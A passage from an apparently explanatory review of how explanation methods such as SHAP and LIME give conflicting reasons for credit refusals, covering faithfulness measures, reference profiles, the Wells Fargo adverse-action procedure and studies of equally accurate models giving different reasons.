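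They then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets, including German Credit, which has 1,000 loan applicants and 20 inputs. Two of the methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, run the model on altered inputs. (KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of input combinations.) The other four use the slopes of the network's output. Disagreement was common, and stronger on German Credit than on a dataset of criminal defendants that has only seven inputs. But on photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the parts of the image very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90.

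Random noise explains little of this disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing. The results for the slope-based methods suggest that methods disagree because they measure different things. The plain slope agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over slightly altered copies of the input, but both disagreed with Integrated Gradients. The plain slope describes the effect of a small change, whereas Integrated Gradients divides up the gap between the network's outputs for the applicant and for a reference profile, so the two can differ even when both are correct.

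People had no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date. Another third concerned a match with intuition, which is evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know what to do, but that figure represents 12 of the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work.

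Later studies of credit models find similar conflicts. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that SHAP and LIME had eight of their top ten inputs in common but ranked them differently. LIME's top input, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. In *XALIGN* (2026), TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for tree-based models), LIME and KernelSHAP gave consistent results for loan duration and credit amount but not for age. TreeSHAP and LIME showed a negative effect for several middle and higher age bands, where KernelSHAP showed almost none.

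Such conflicts can matter legally. Ponomareva and Caenazzo, of the firm Riskcare, applied several methods to a neural network that predicts credit card default. According to *No silver bullet for AI explainability*, an article from Risk.net, one method showed gender, education and marital status to be significant factors, while another showed that the output was particularly sensitive to late payments. Ponomareva and Caenazzo recommend combining the methods, which is sensible for a developer looking for problems, but a lender that has to send one list of reasons could choose whichever explanation is less awkward for it.

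### Settings that change the reasons

A lender that uses Shapley values must still choose whether to divide the default probability $p$, the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or the decision itself among the inputs. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that, for the same simple model, this choice can change which inputs rank highest and even the sign of an input's Shapley value.

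For example, suppose that a short credit history alone gives an applicant a default probability of 2%, and high card use alone gives 1%. If the applicant has also paid late, the probability is 40% with a short history and 45% with high card use. With three inputs, the gap between two Shapley values is the average of the gaps with and without the late payment. In probabilities, short history is 1 point ahead without the late payment and 5 points behind with it, so high card use is 2 points ahead on average. In log-odds, short history is 0.70 ahead without the late payment and 0.20 behind with it, so short history is 0.25 ahead on average. The two reasons therefore change order when the same model's output is measured in log-odds instead of probabilities.

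The choice of reference profile can also change the explanation. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of the available revolving credit. The applicant's largest disadvantage was the delinquency when compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, but it was revolving credit use when compared with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and used 27% of their credit on average.

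*Do not explain without context* (2021) gives another credit example, in which the importance of an input depends on whether the reference applicants are all customers, those who repaid or those who defaulted. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) concludes that the question should determine the reference data. An explanation of why the bank refused someone instead of approving them should compare that person with approved applicants.

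When inputs are correlated, the explanation also depends on whether the interventional or observational version of Shapley values is used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the two can contradict each other on credit inputs such as age, time as a customer and account balance, and recommends the interventional version as the default.

LIME's corresponding setting is the width of the neighbourhood. Suppose a refused applicant uses 50% of a card limit, and the network's default probability is 14% for any card use between 40% and 60% but 22% above 70%. With a narrow neighbourhood, the fitted line is flat and card use appears irrelevant. With a wide one, the line slopes upwards and card use appears to be a reason for the refusal. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) rejects LIME for refusals because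 the refused applicant and an accepted one may be too far apart for any local line to describe the difference.

Random sampling usually matters less. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) explained a fixed model's predictions for 120 people in US census data, then repeated the process with new random draws. The median correlation between the two rankings of inputs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME, and the top three inputs typically stayed the same. A bank can reduce this noise further by drawing more samples, but this would not correct a badly chosen reference profile.

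Patel found a much larger effect from a routine step in data preparation. Rounding age to one of three values changed the predicted class for only 5.8% of people, but the typical change in age's KernelSHAP value was 59 times the change between repeated runs. The overall ranking of inputs barely moved, so a list of top reasons would not have shown this. Part of the change in age's value was legitimate, since the model was receiving different ages.

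### Three measures of faithfulness

A validator with two conflicting explanations might hope to measure the faithfulness of each and keep the better one. Shanklin and colleagues examine three published measures. Write $h(x)$ for a score that is higher when the model supports the refusal more strongly, $\phi$ for a list of attributions, and $R$ for a list of reasons. Then

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I-[h(x)-h(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

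$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R)=h(x)-h(x^{R}),\qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R)=h(x)-h(x^{\setminus R})$$

Infidelity, $\mathrm{INFD}$, is the average squared error when attributions are used to predict changes in the score, so lower is better. For a randomly chosen change $I$ to the application, the predicted change in the score is $\phi^{\top}I$, the sum of each input's change multiplied by its attribution.

Sufficiency, $\mathrm{SUFF}$, tests whether the listed reasons are enough to produce the score. It uses the input $x^{R}$, which keeps the applicant's values for the inputs in $R$ and resets all the others to the reference profile. A small fall in the score is better. Comprehensiveness, $\mathrm{COMP}$, tests whether the score depends on the listed reasons. It uses $x^{\setminus R}$, which resets only the inputs in $R$, so a large fall is better.

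A small example shows how sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. A model adds 4 points for a short credit history, high card use or both, and 3 points for a recent late payment. An applicant with all three problems scores 7, while the reference profile, which has none, scores 0. Two possible explanations of the applicant's score each give a single reason.

| | "Short credit history" | "Recent late payment" |
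|---|---|---|
| Score with only this problem left | 4 | 3 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 3 | 4 |
| Score with only this problem removed | 7 | 4 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0 | 3 |

"Short credit history" is the more faithful explanation when measured by sufficiency, because that problem alone accounts for 4 of the 7 points. But "recent late payment" is more faithful when measured by comprehensiveness, because removing the short history changes nothing while card use remains high.

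Infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, depending on how the test changes the inputs. The Shapley values in this example are 2 for short history, 2 for card use and 3 for late payment. An alternative attribution of 0, 0 and 3 gives the effect of removing each problem alone. If the test changes one input at a time, infidelity is 0 for the alternative and about 2.7 for the Shapley values. If it resets all three inputs together, infidelity is 0 for the Shapley values and 16 for the alternative.

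Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which each of the three measures ranks a different attribution as best. The model has four inputs and gives a score of 20. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two inputs with the largest attributions.

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
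| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Measures also disagree on real data. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), Barr, Fatsi and colleagues at the bank Capital One used three measures to rank explanations of neural networks trained on public tabular datasets, and found little consensus. One measure disturbs the $k$ most important inputs and records how far the prediction moves, but there is no theoretical rule for choosing $k$. On a dataset of spam emails, one choice of reference data came out best when $k$ was 11 or less, another when it was between 12 and 41, and a third above that.

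Barr and colleagues also tested the measures by starting with the correct attributions for a simple model and scrambling a growing share of them, which should steadily lower measured faithfulness. Only one of the three measures behaved as expected, so some disagreement does come from poor measures. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes grading measures by their diagnosticity, the probability that a measure ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. This requires already knowing which explanation is more faithful. The study used random explanations as the less faithful ones, so a good grade shows that a measure can detect a random explanation, but doesn't show that it can identify whether SHAP or LIME is more faithful.

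Faithfulness measures also disagree outside finance. In *DocXEval* (2026), which tests explanations of models that read documents, the infidelity measure was uncorrelated with the other faithfulness measures. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that how a measure ranks an explanation method can depend on whether the two work in similar ways, and warns of selection bias in choosing measures.

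### Faithful to which claim?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of these measures are not competing attempts to measure one quantity. Each tests a different claim that an explanation could be making. To make the differences visible, they write a faithfulness measure as

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e;x)=\underset{\omega\sim\nu}{\mathrm{Agg}}\;\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation and $\omega$ is a comparison between the applicant and an altered application. The distribution $\nu$ determines which comparisons the test makes, $\ell$ scores the model's response to each one, and $\mathrm{Agg}$ combines the scores into a single number, usually by averaging them. A specification is a particular choice of $\nu$, $\ell$ and $\mathrm{Agg}$.

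| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Randomly altered applications | Squared error of the change the attributions predict | Average |
| Sufficiency | One application that keeps only the listed reasons | How much of the score remains | None needed |
| Comprehensiveness | One application without the listed reasons | How far the score falls | None needed |
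| Faithfulness correlation | Applications with a random group of inputs reset | The fall in score, paired with the group's total attribution | Correlation |

They rewrite eight published measures in this form, and each rewritten version ranks every pair of explanations as the original does. They then consider three possible sources of the disagreement. People might have rival ideas of faithfulness, as they do of fairness, or they might share an idea that is incomplete until applied to a particular use. The measures might also all be imperfect ways of measuring the same quantity.

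Shanklin and colleagues favour the view that faithfulness is incompletely specified. Imperfect measurement cannot fully explain why the measures disagree, since sufficiency and comprehensiveness would differ even if both were calculated without error. They also do not think the measures reflect rival concepts, because all eight judge an explanation by the model's scores for the applicant and for altered applications.

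They also give an argument that does not depend on the formulas. Faithfulness is a form of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate. A list containing "short credit history" could mean that the refusal depended on the short history, or that the short history was enough to cause it. In the 7-point example, removing the short history leaves the score unchanged, so the score does not depend on it in that sense. But if 4 points were enough for a refusal, the short history alone would be enough to cause one. The list doesn't show which meaning applies, so the reader has to work it out from the list's purpose.

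The argument that no rival concepts are involved is weaker. The framework includes only measures that compare a fixed model's outputs, so agreement on that standard partly results from the selection. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the network's internal calculations would reject all eight. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and lists of reasons that people test through inputs and outputs. Within that limit it seems right, and it explains why the search for a single best measure has produced so little agreement.

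They identify three kinds of consideration that could justify a specification: what the explanation is supposed to explain, what the governing rules require, and what purposes the disclosure serves. They test the idea on adverse action notices, which US creditors send when they refuse credit.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

Their test case is the method of Nair and colleagues, who worked on model risk at the US bank Wells Fargo. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The method starts with a refused applicant $x^{D}$ and an accepted reference profile $x^{A}$, and divides the difference in log-odds between them:

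$$f(x^{D})-f(x^{A})=\sum_k E_k$$

Each share $E_k$ is a Baseline Shapley value, the version that uses a single reference profile. The lender ranks the shares and reports the largest as the reasons for refusal.

Nair and colleagues demonstrated the method on simulated credit card data for 50,000 customers. They trained a neural network with 10 inputs and constrained it so that, for example, more past-due accounts could never lower the default probability. The bank would refuse anyone whose default probability was above 25%. They set each input in the reference profile to its 75th percentile, which gave a default probability of 1.6%.

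One refused applicant had a default probability of 29.4%. The applicant's short credit history accounted for about 60% of the gap in log-odds, and the number of recent credit inquiries for another 31%. The method can also combine related inputs into factor groups, which avoids giving the same reason twice. For a second applicant, with a default probability of 85.8%, the two largest shares from separate inputs were accounts at least 30 days past due (31%) and the total amount past due (29%). A notice with two reasons would have listed delinquency twice and left out credit age (27%).

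After Nair and colleagues combined the three delinquency measures, delinquency accounted for 76% and credit age for 30%. The shares total more than 100% because the applicant's balances slightly reduced the score. Grouping also avoids some unrealistic mixtures, such as an applicant with a large past-due amount but no past-due accounts. But the grouping is another choice that can determine which reasons the applicant sees.

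Shanklin and colleagues ask what standard of faithfulness this ranking implies. For a notice $N$ that reports $k$ of $m$ factor groups, they show that the procedure ranks notices in the same order as

$$\underset{D\sim\kappa}{\mathrm{Corr}}\Big(h(x)-h(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N\cap D|}{k}\Big),\qquad \kappa(D)\propto\frac{1}{\binom{m}{|D|}\,|D|\,(m-|D|)}$$

The test resets a random set $D$ of factor groups to the reference profile. The correlation is between the resulting fall in log-odds and the share of the notice's reasons that belong to $D$. A notice scores well if resetting more of its reasons tends to produce a larger fall. The weights $\kappa$ are larger for sets that contain very few or nearly all of the factor groups.

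This opens two choices to scrutiny, the reference profile and the treatment of factors that act together. All three kinds of consideration favor a reference profile near the approval limit. A notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them. One of the regulator's examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. And an applicant who wants to qualify next time needs to know how they fell short of approval. A reference profile at 1.6%, when the limit is 25%, describes an excellent customer. Nair and colleagues' method allows a reference closer to the limit, although their demonstration did not use one.

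### Factors that count only together

How to treat interactions is harder to settle. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, an applicant has a short credit history, high card use, delinquency and inquiries. The first two raise the log-odds by 4, but only when both are present. Delinquency raises them by 3 and inquiries by 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if this factor alone is corrected |
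|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley values split the joint effect of credit history and card use equally between them, so a notice that lists two reasons gives delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the card use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than any other single correction. If the credit bureau had recorded the card use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

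Shanklin and colleagues give a case in which ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also fails. Suppose the 4-point penalty applies if either problem is present, as in model C of the earlier two-flag example. Correcting one problem then changes nothing while the other remains, so both score zero in the ranking, although together they carry the largest penalty. A notice based on this ranking could omit both problems, and an applicant who corrected everything on it would still have the whole penalty.

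Ranking by single corrections can mislead even in the original example, as the effects of correcting two factors at once show.

| Reasons on the notice | How the lender chose them | Best single correction | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | Largest Shapley values | 3 | 5.5 |
| Short history, high card use | Largest single corrections | 4 | 4 |
| High card use, delinquency | Largest combined correction | 4 | 7 |

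The right notice depends on what the applicant needs from it. If the applicant is 3.5 above the limit, correcting the card use alone would be enough, but the notice based on Shapley values omits it. If the applicant is 5 above the limit, correcting both factors on that notice would be enough, but correcting the history and the card use would not. The best two factors to correct are high card use and delinquency, but neither simple ranking produces that pair.

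Nair and colleagues can still defend the Shapley ranking because it divides the whole gap without counting any part twice, which is a reasonable way to decide how much each factor contributed. Shanklin and colleagues accept that this counts in its favour, but they object that a fair division of the gap does not by itself show which factors a notice should report first. They do not propose a replacement rule.

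### Does the firm get to choose its own standard?

Once a lender specifies what its reasons mean, they can be judged true or false. If the notice is supposed to list the two corrections that would lower the applicant's risk most, then "delinquency and inquiries" is false in the example above, however carefully the software computed the Shapley values. Some explanations fail under very different specifications. In the 7-point example, a reason based on an input the model ignores would get the worst possible result for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

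But the framework does not specify who makes the claim, and in practice it will often be the lender. US rules require lenders to give accurate principal reasons but do not prescribe a method for selecting them. A lender could therefore say that its reasons are the largest Shapley shares, and its notices would then be perfectly faithful by definition. The reconstruction of Nair and colleagues' procedure shows how easily this can happen, because the notices that score highest on the reconstructed measure are exactly the ones the procedure selects. Shanklin and colleagues use the reconstruction to expose the procedure's assumptions, but a lender could misuse it as proof that its notices had passed a test.

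The best-supported choice of reference is an applicant close to the approval limit. This rules out using an excellent customer, but it can still leave two defensible main reasons for one refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov took their reference applicants from people at or just inside the limit, much as Shanklin and colleagues recommend, and the main reason still changed from delinquency to revolving credit depending on which passing applicants they used.

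So a faithfulness standard can constrain a lender only if the lender cannot adjust it to fit the result. Before seeing the explanations, the lender would have to state the intended claim, the reference applicants, the factor groups, the output scale and the measure, and justify each choice by the notice's purpose. A validator could then check whether the reasons met that standard and rerun the explanation with other defensible settings to see how many applicants would receive a different main reason.

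## Do equally accurate models give the same reasons?

Even if a lender fixes every setting of its explanation procedure, the main reason for a refusal can still depend on which network it uses. Networks A and C both put the refused applicant's default probability at 18%, but the main reason was debt under network A and late payments under network C. How serious this is for a real lender depends on how closely its data determine the model and how much the models that fit the data differ.

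### Why many models fit equally well

Often the bank has too few records of the borrowers the networks disagree about to tell which network is right. Suppose only 30 past borrowers had two late payments but ordinary debts. Network A gives them a default probability of 7% and network C gives them 15%, so A predicts about two defaults in the group and C predicts four or five. If three of the 30 defaulted, the records would fit both networks. With 3,000 such borrowers, the predictions would be 210 and 450 defaults, and the bank could easily see which network was wrong.

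Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, calls causes of this kind statistical, because they shrink as data accumulate. Structural causes persist however much data of the same kind a lender collects. For example, lenders see repayments only from people they approved. If a lender has always refused applicants with two late payments, another ten years of records won't show how those people would have behaved. More data also won't supply facts that the lender never records, such as why a payment was late.

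The training problem itself can also lead to equally accurate models that differ. Training searches for weights with a low loss, and for a neural network this search can end at many sets of weights that are about equally good. Some of these differ only in how the weights are arranged. A programmer could reorder the 20 units in one layer in about $2.4\times10^{18}$ ways without changing any output, so an explanation based only on outputs would stay the same. Other sets of weights produce networks that treat some applicants differently.

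The end point of the search depends on what Parikh calls procedural causes, such as the random starting weights, the order in which the software reads the data, and when training stops. Ganesh and colleagues note that developers make some of these choices for a known effect and others by convention. Developers choose the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws, arbitrarily.

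All these causes have a larger effect when inputs are correlated. In Parikh's example, two inputs have a correlation of about 0.99, and a model can rely on either one or almost any mixture of them with nearly the same error. Parikh also cites results on credit data from FICO, the US credit-scoring company. Boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) relied heavily on an external risk estimate, and shuffling that input raised their loss by 18%. A logistic regression relied on the share of revolving credit in use, and shuffling that input raised its loss by 23%.

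The models in the FICO comparison were not all strictly equal in performance. A random forest had an AUC of 0.757, a neural network 0.792 and the logistic regression 0.801. AUC, or AUROC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Many lenders would consider the gap between the forest and the logistic regression a good reason to reject the forest.

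A lender may not be able to escape the problem by making its models more accurate. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) prove in *Model Multiplicity* that models must converge as their error approaches the lowest any model could achieve, but they argue that models in practice are far from that limit. Lenders usually gain accuracy by using more flexible models, which are also more sensitive to the training sample and to random choices, so more accurate models can disagree more.

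### When a reason changes sign

For a linear model it is possible to calculate exactly when equally good models can give opposite reasons. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, did this in 2022 for ridge regression, which chooses coefficients $\theta$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y^{(j)}-\theta^{\top}x^{(j)}\big)^2+\alpha\sum_k\theta_k^2$$

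The first term is the average squared error over $n$ past cases with outcomes $y^{(j)}$. The second is a penalty, of strength $\alpha$, that discourages large coefficients. If each input is measured from its average and the reference profile is the average applicant, the Shapley value of input $k$ is

$$\phi_k=\theta_k x_k$$

Since the applicant's data $x_k$ are fixed, the attribution changes sign exactly when the coefficient $\theta_k$ does. Equally accurate models can therefore give attributions of opposite sign exactly when the Rashomon set, here all coefficients whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, contains both positive and negative values of $\theta_k$.

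The set is an ellipsoid centred on the best coefficients $\theta^*$. If the inputs are uncorrelated, and $v_k$ is the variance of input $k$, its coefficient can lie anywhere in the range

$$\theta_k^*\pm\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{v_k+\alpha}}$$

The sign can therefore reverse if the best coefficient is close to zero or the input hardly varies between applicants. Brunet and colleagues also show that the range widens when two inputs are positively correlated. If both have variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$, the range for either coefficient is

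$$\theta_k^*\pm\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha)}{(1+\alpha)^2-\rho^2}}$$

The next table shows how far a coefficient can move in either direction when $\epsilon=0.01$. If the outcome also has variance 1, this tolerance is 1% of that variance.

| Correlation between the two inputs | Almost no penalty ($\alpha\approx0$) | Penalty $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
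| 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.22 |

Suppose the best coefficient for card balances is 0.2. If balances are uncorrelated with total debts, high balances raise the predicted risk in every model in the set. If the correlation is 0.9 and there is almost no penalty, the coefficient can be anywhere from −0.03 to 0.43, so high balances lower the predicted risk in some of the models. Raising one coefficient and lowering the other hardly changes the predictions, because the two inputs nearly always rise and fall together.

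A stronger penalty narrows the range by ruling out some of the models that fit the data, but the data are no more informative about the two inputs. In a linear model, a reversed coefficient reverses the reason for every applicant, which a validator could notice by reading the model. In a neural network, the reversal can affect only some applicants, so Brunet and colleagues ran experiments.

### Experiments on credit and insurance data

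The researchers used three public datasets, which record missed payments by credit card customers in Taiwan, serious delinquency among borrowers (Give Me Some Credit), and claims by customers of the Brazilian insurer Porto Seguro. For each dataset, they tried 408 combinations of model type and settings, covering logistic regression and two kinds of neural network. They trained each combination with three random seeds, which gave 1,224 models per dataset.

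From these they formed two collections of nearly equivalent models. The Rashomon collection contained the 36 models in the top 3% by AUROC, which could differ in type, settings and seed. For the retraining collection, they trained the best combination of type and settings 100 times on the same data, changing only the seed.

Brunet and colleagues then computed Shapley values for 1,000 people held out of training. All models in a comparison used the same reference applicants and the same random draws, so two models with identical outputs would have received identical explanations. They counted a disagreement when the three inputs with the largest attributions were different, regardless of order, or when one of the three had the opposite sign. They also recorded how often at least one leading input reversed its sign, raising a person's estimated risk under one model and lowering it under the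 other.

The results below use 100 randomly chosen applicants as the reference set. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons between two models, averaged over the 1,000 people.

| Data and collection | Top three differ | A top-three input reverses | Top five differ | A top-five input reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card, new seed only | 51.1 | 2.3 | 67.2 | 9.3 |
| Credit card, best 36 models | 79.4 | 36.5 | 90.3 | 54.9 |
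| Give Me Some Credit, new seed only | 35.6 | 2.4 | 47.1 | 10.4 |
| Give Me Some Credit, best 36 models | 59.9 | 11.1 | 69.8 | 29.0 |
| Porto Seguro, new seed only | 43.4 | 0.2 | 60.9 | 0.6 |
| Porto Seguro, best 36 models | 76.6 | 13.0 | 89.2 | 23.6 |

On the card data, retraining the same network with a new seed changed a person's top three reasons about half the time, and switching between two of the best models changed them about four times in five. Retraining alone rarely produced outright contradictions, but more than a third of comparisons between the best models reversed a top-three input. When Brunet and colleagues instead used a single average applicant as the reference, the top three differed more often in every row. For retraining on the card data, the figure rose from 51.1% to 72.1%.

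The decisions changed much less than the reasons. With a threshold that accepted half of all applicants, two models from the same collection disagreed about whether to accept an applicant in 4.35% to 12.7% of cases, depending on the dataset and collection. Most people whose reasons changed would have received the same decision.

Some of the disagreements would matter little to an applicant. Replacing one of three reasons counts as much as replacing all three, and two inputs of nearly equal importance can easily swap places at the cut-off. The card data also contain a separate repayment record for each month, so replacing July's record with June's in the top three would count as a disagreement, even though a lender might describe both as "recent late payments". Grouping related inputs, as Nair and colleagues did at Wells Fargo, would probably lower the disagreement rates.

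The comparison also included both accepted and refused applicants, and the leading inputs could count for or against a person. An adverse action notice, by contrast, gives only the reasons for refusal. The seed for the best 36 models also determined which part of the data each one was trained on, so the jump from 51.1% to 79.4% combines the effects of different model types, settings and training samples.

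The same input can also raise the prediction in one model and lower it in another, which is harder to dismiss as a matter of labelling. Brunet and colleagues plotted the explanations for one card customer whose reasons were less consistent than those of about 90% of the other customers. The networks differed only in their random seed and gave this customer similar probabilities, but one month's repayment record was among the top five inputs for some networks and had the opposite effect in others.

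### Stable predictions with unstable reasons

A validator might hope to find the applicants with unstable reasons by looking for unstable predictions, which are cheaper to compute. Brunet and colleagues tested this with a standard measure of disagreement between $m$ models about a probability:

$$U(x)=H\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}f_i(x)\Big)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}H\big(f_i(x)\big)$$

$H$ is entropy, which is zero when a prediction is certain and largest when the predicted probability is 50%. $U(x)$ is zero when all the models give the same probability, and it grows when they make confident but conflicting predictions. $U(x)$ is zero for networks A and C, although they give different main reasons.

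On the card and insurance data, $U$ had almost no correlation with the agreement between explanations (−0.17 to 0.23). If stable predictions came with stable reasons, the correlation would be strongly negative. On Give Me Some Credit it was between −0.34 and −0.58, so there $U$ would help a validator somewhat, but not enough to rely on.

Equally accurate models can give different reasons because a prediction depends on a model's output at one point, while an explanation depends on how the output changes around that point or between that point and the reference profile. Brunet and colleagues trained 200 small networks on artificial data with two inputs and kept the best 3%, whose accuracy was between 93.3% and 93.6%. At some points these networks agreed closely on the probability, but their slopes pointed in very different directions. The nearest point at which the decision would change also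 differed between networks.

### The Bank of England experiment

In a Bank of England staff paper, *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation* (2023), Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues report even stronger results on the same card data. They trained 144 networks, one for each combination of four seeds, two training lengths, three learning rates, three layer sizes and two training algorithms. They explained the networks with DeepLift SHAP, a fast method that approximates Shapley values by working backwards through a network's layers.

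Repayment status in the last month before default was the most important input in 34% of the networks with a test accuracy above 78%, and the least important in another 34%. Sex was the most important input in 9% or 12% of these networks (the paper gives both figures). Logistic regression, by contrast, gave stable coefficients.

The weakness of this experiment is that it judged models by their accuracy. In the card data, 77.88% of customers paid on time, so a model that predicted "will pay" for everybody would be right 77.88% of the time. The networks' accuracy was between 78% and 80%. Kumar and colleagues tested on a fifth of the 30,000 customers, and a random sample of 6,000 could easily contain 78% good payers. Some of the networks may therefore have learned very little about who defaults, and the ranking of their inputs would then depend heavily on their random starting weights. That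 could explain why the most recent repayment record, an obvious warning sign, ranked last in a third of them. Selecting models by AUROC, as Brunet and colleagues did, avoids this problem because a model that predicts the same outcome for everyone scores no better than chance.

The paper's summary comparison has a different problem. Kumar and colleagues measured how far apart each pair of networks was, in predictions and in explanations, and converted each distance $d$ to a score:

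$$\text{similarity}=100\times\frac{d_{\max}-d}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}$$

Scores range from 0 for the most different pair to 100 for the most similar. After allowing for differences in settings, the baseline score was 73.9 for predictions and 52.8 for explanations, and the paper concludes that the predictions were more alike than the explanations.

But $d_{\max}$ and $d_{\min}$ come from the predictions for one score and from the explanations for the other, so each score depends on its own most extreme pairs. Suppose a typical pair is 0.01 apart and the most similar pair is identical. If the most different pair is 0.04 apart, the typical pair scores 75, and if the most different pair is 0.02 apart, it scores 50. A single unusual network could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between 73.9 and 52.8. In the same regression, a change of seed lowered the prediction score by 8.3 and the explanation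 score by 3.9. As with the headline result, the two scores aren't comparable, so this difference doesn't show that changing the seed affects predictions more than explanations.

The contrast with logistic regression is less informative than it looks, because the study's method almost guaranteed that result. Kumar and colleagues varied the logistic models mainly by changing the solver, the algorithm that finds the coefficients, and the penalties recommended for each solver. Logistic regression normally has a single best solution, so different solvers should all find it, as they partly acknowledge. A fairer test would be to refit the model on different samples of customers, or to include all logistic models with nearly the lowest loss. The ridge result suggests that some coefficients on correlated inputs would then change substantially, and the six monthly repayment records in these data are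 likely to be correlated.

Kumar and colleagues ran a second experiment on daily returns of 75 large UK companies, using networks designed for sequences. Returns of the housebuilder Barratt were the most important input in 12% of the networks and the least important in 31%. Daily returns are hard to predict, so these networks, too, may have differed because they found few real patterns. During the 2007–08 financial crisis, the networks' predictions became more alike, but their explanations still differed. If many firms traded on such networks, a supervisor who saw varied explanations could wrongly conclude that the firms were behaving differently.

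### Which random choices matter

Neither experiment separates the effects of different random choices in training. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* does so by training four groups of 100 networks each. In the first group only the starting weights vary, in the second only the order of the data, and in the third only dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. In the fourth group all three vary, as they normally would. The study compares explanations only between networks that predict the same class for the same case.

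On tabular data, varying the networks' starting weights changed the explanations more than varying dropout or the order of the data did. Varying all three together gave results close to those for starting weights alone, and the pattern was similar for four attribution methods. Varying the starting weights also produced fewer networks with close to the best accuracy, but those networks disagreed more in both their predictions and the inputs that mattered most to them. A validator therefore can't judge how varied the reasons will be by counting the models with near-best accuracy.

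The study's datasets describe spoken letters, handwritten digits and artificial waveforms. None is financial, so the ranking of causes may not carry over to credit. The study recommends that developers fix and record each source of randomness separately. This lets a bank reproduce a network exactly, but it doesn't help the bank choose between seed 10 and seed 20.

Randomness in the explanation software can look like a difference between models. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare the two in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They varied the training seed while holding the explanation settings fixed, then held the model fixed and drew new sets of 100 reference applicants. They call both kinds of variation "explanation multiplicity". Retraining generally caused more disagreement than redrawing the reference applicants on smaller datasets, such as German Credit (988 cases), and less on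 larger ones, such as Give Me Some Credit (45,000).

This fits the distinction between statistical causes and the rest. More data restrict the model, but a sample of 100 reference applicants is just as noisy whether the bank has a thousand customers or a million. The effect can be large for an individual. In one confident refusal from German Credit, two runs on the same trained model shared none of their top three reasons. In the study of census data, Patel found almost no change between repeated KernelSHAP runs, so the amount of noise varies between set-ups. Using more reference applicants would reduce this noise but would not remove disagreement between models, the only kind Brunet and colleagues measured.

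### Unfaithful explanations or different models?

Unstable reasons are sometimes taken as a sign that the explanations are unfaithful. Kumar and colleagues lean towards this view when they warn that explanations of fragile networks may not show how the model works. Brunet and colleagues suggest that the instability may instead result from high fidelity, since an accurate explanation should change when the model does.

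In the ridge example the explanations are faithful because the attribution $\theta_k x_k$ describes the model exactly. If its sign differs between two models, they treat the input in opposite ways. Part of this also holds for networks. Write the explanation as $A(f,x,s)$ again, and suppose that the procedure $A$ uses only the model's outputs and that the settings $s$, including all random draws, are the same for both models. Two models with identical outputs then get identical explanations, so if the explanations differ, the models must give different outputs for at least one of the altered applications that the procedure tried.

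Every disagreement that Brunet and colleagues counted therefore reflects a real difference between two models. The argument doesn't apply to the Bank of England experiment, because DeepLift SHAP works through a network's layers and could give different attributions to two networks with the same outputs. Kumar and colleagues accept that DeepLift SHAP's approximation errors may account for some of the variation they found.

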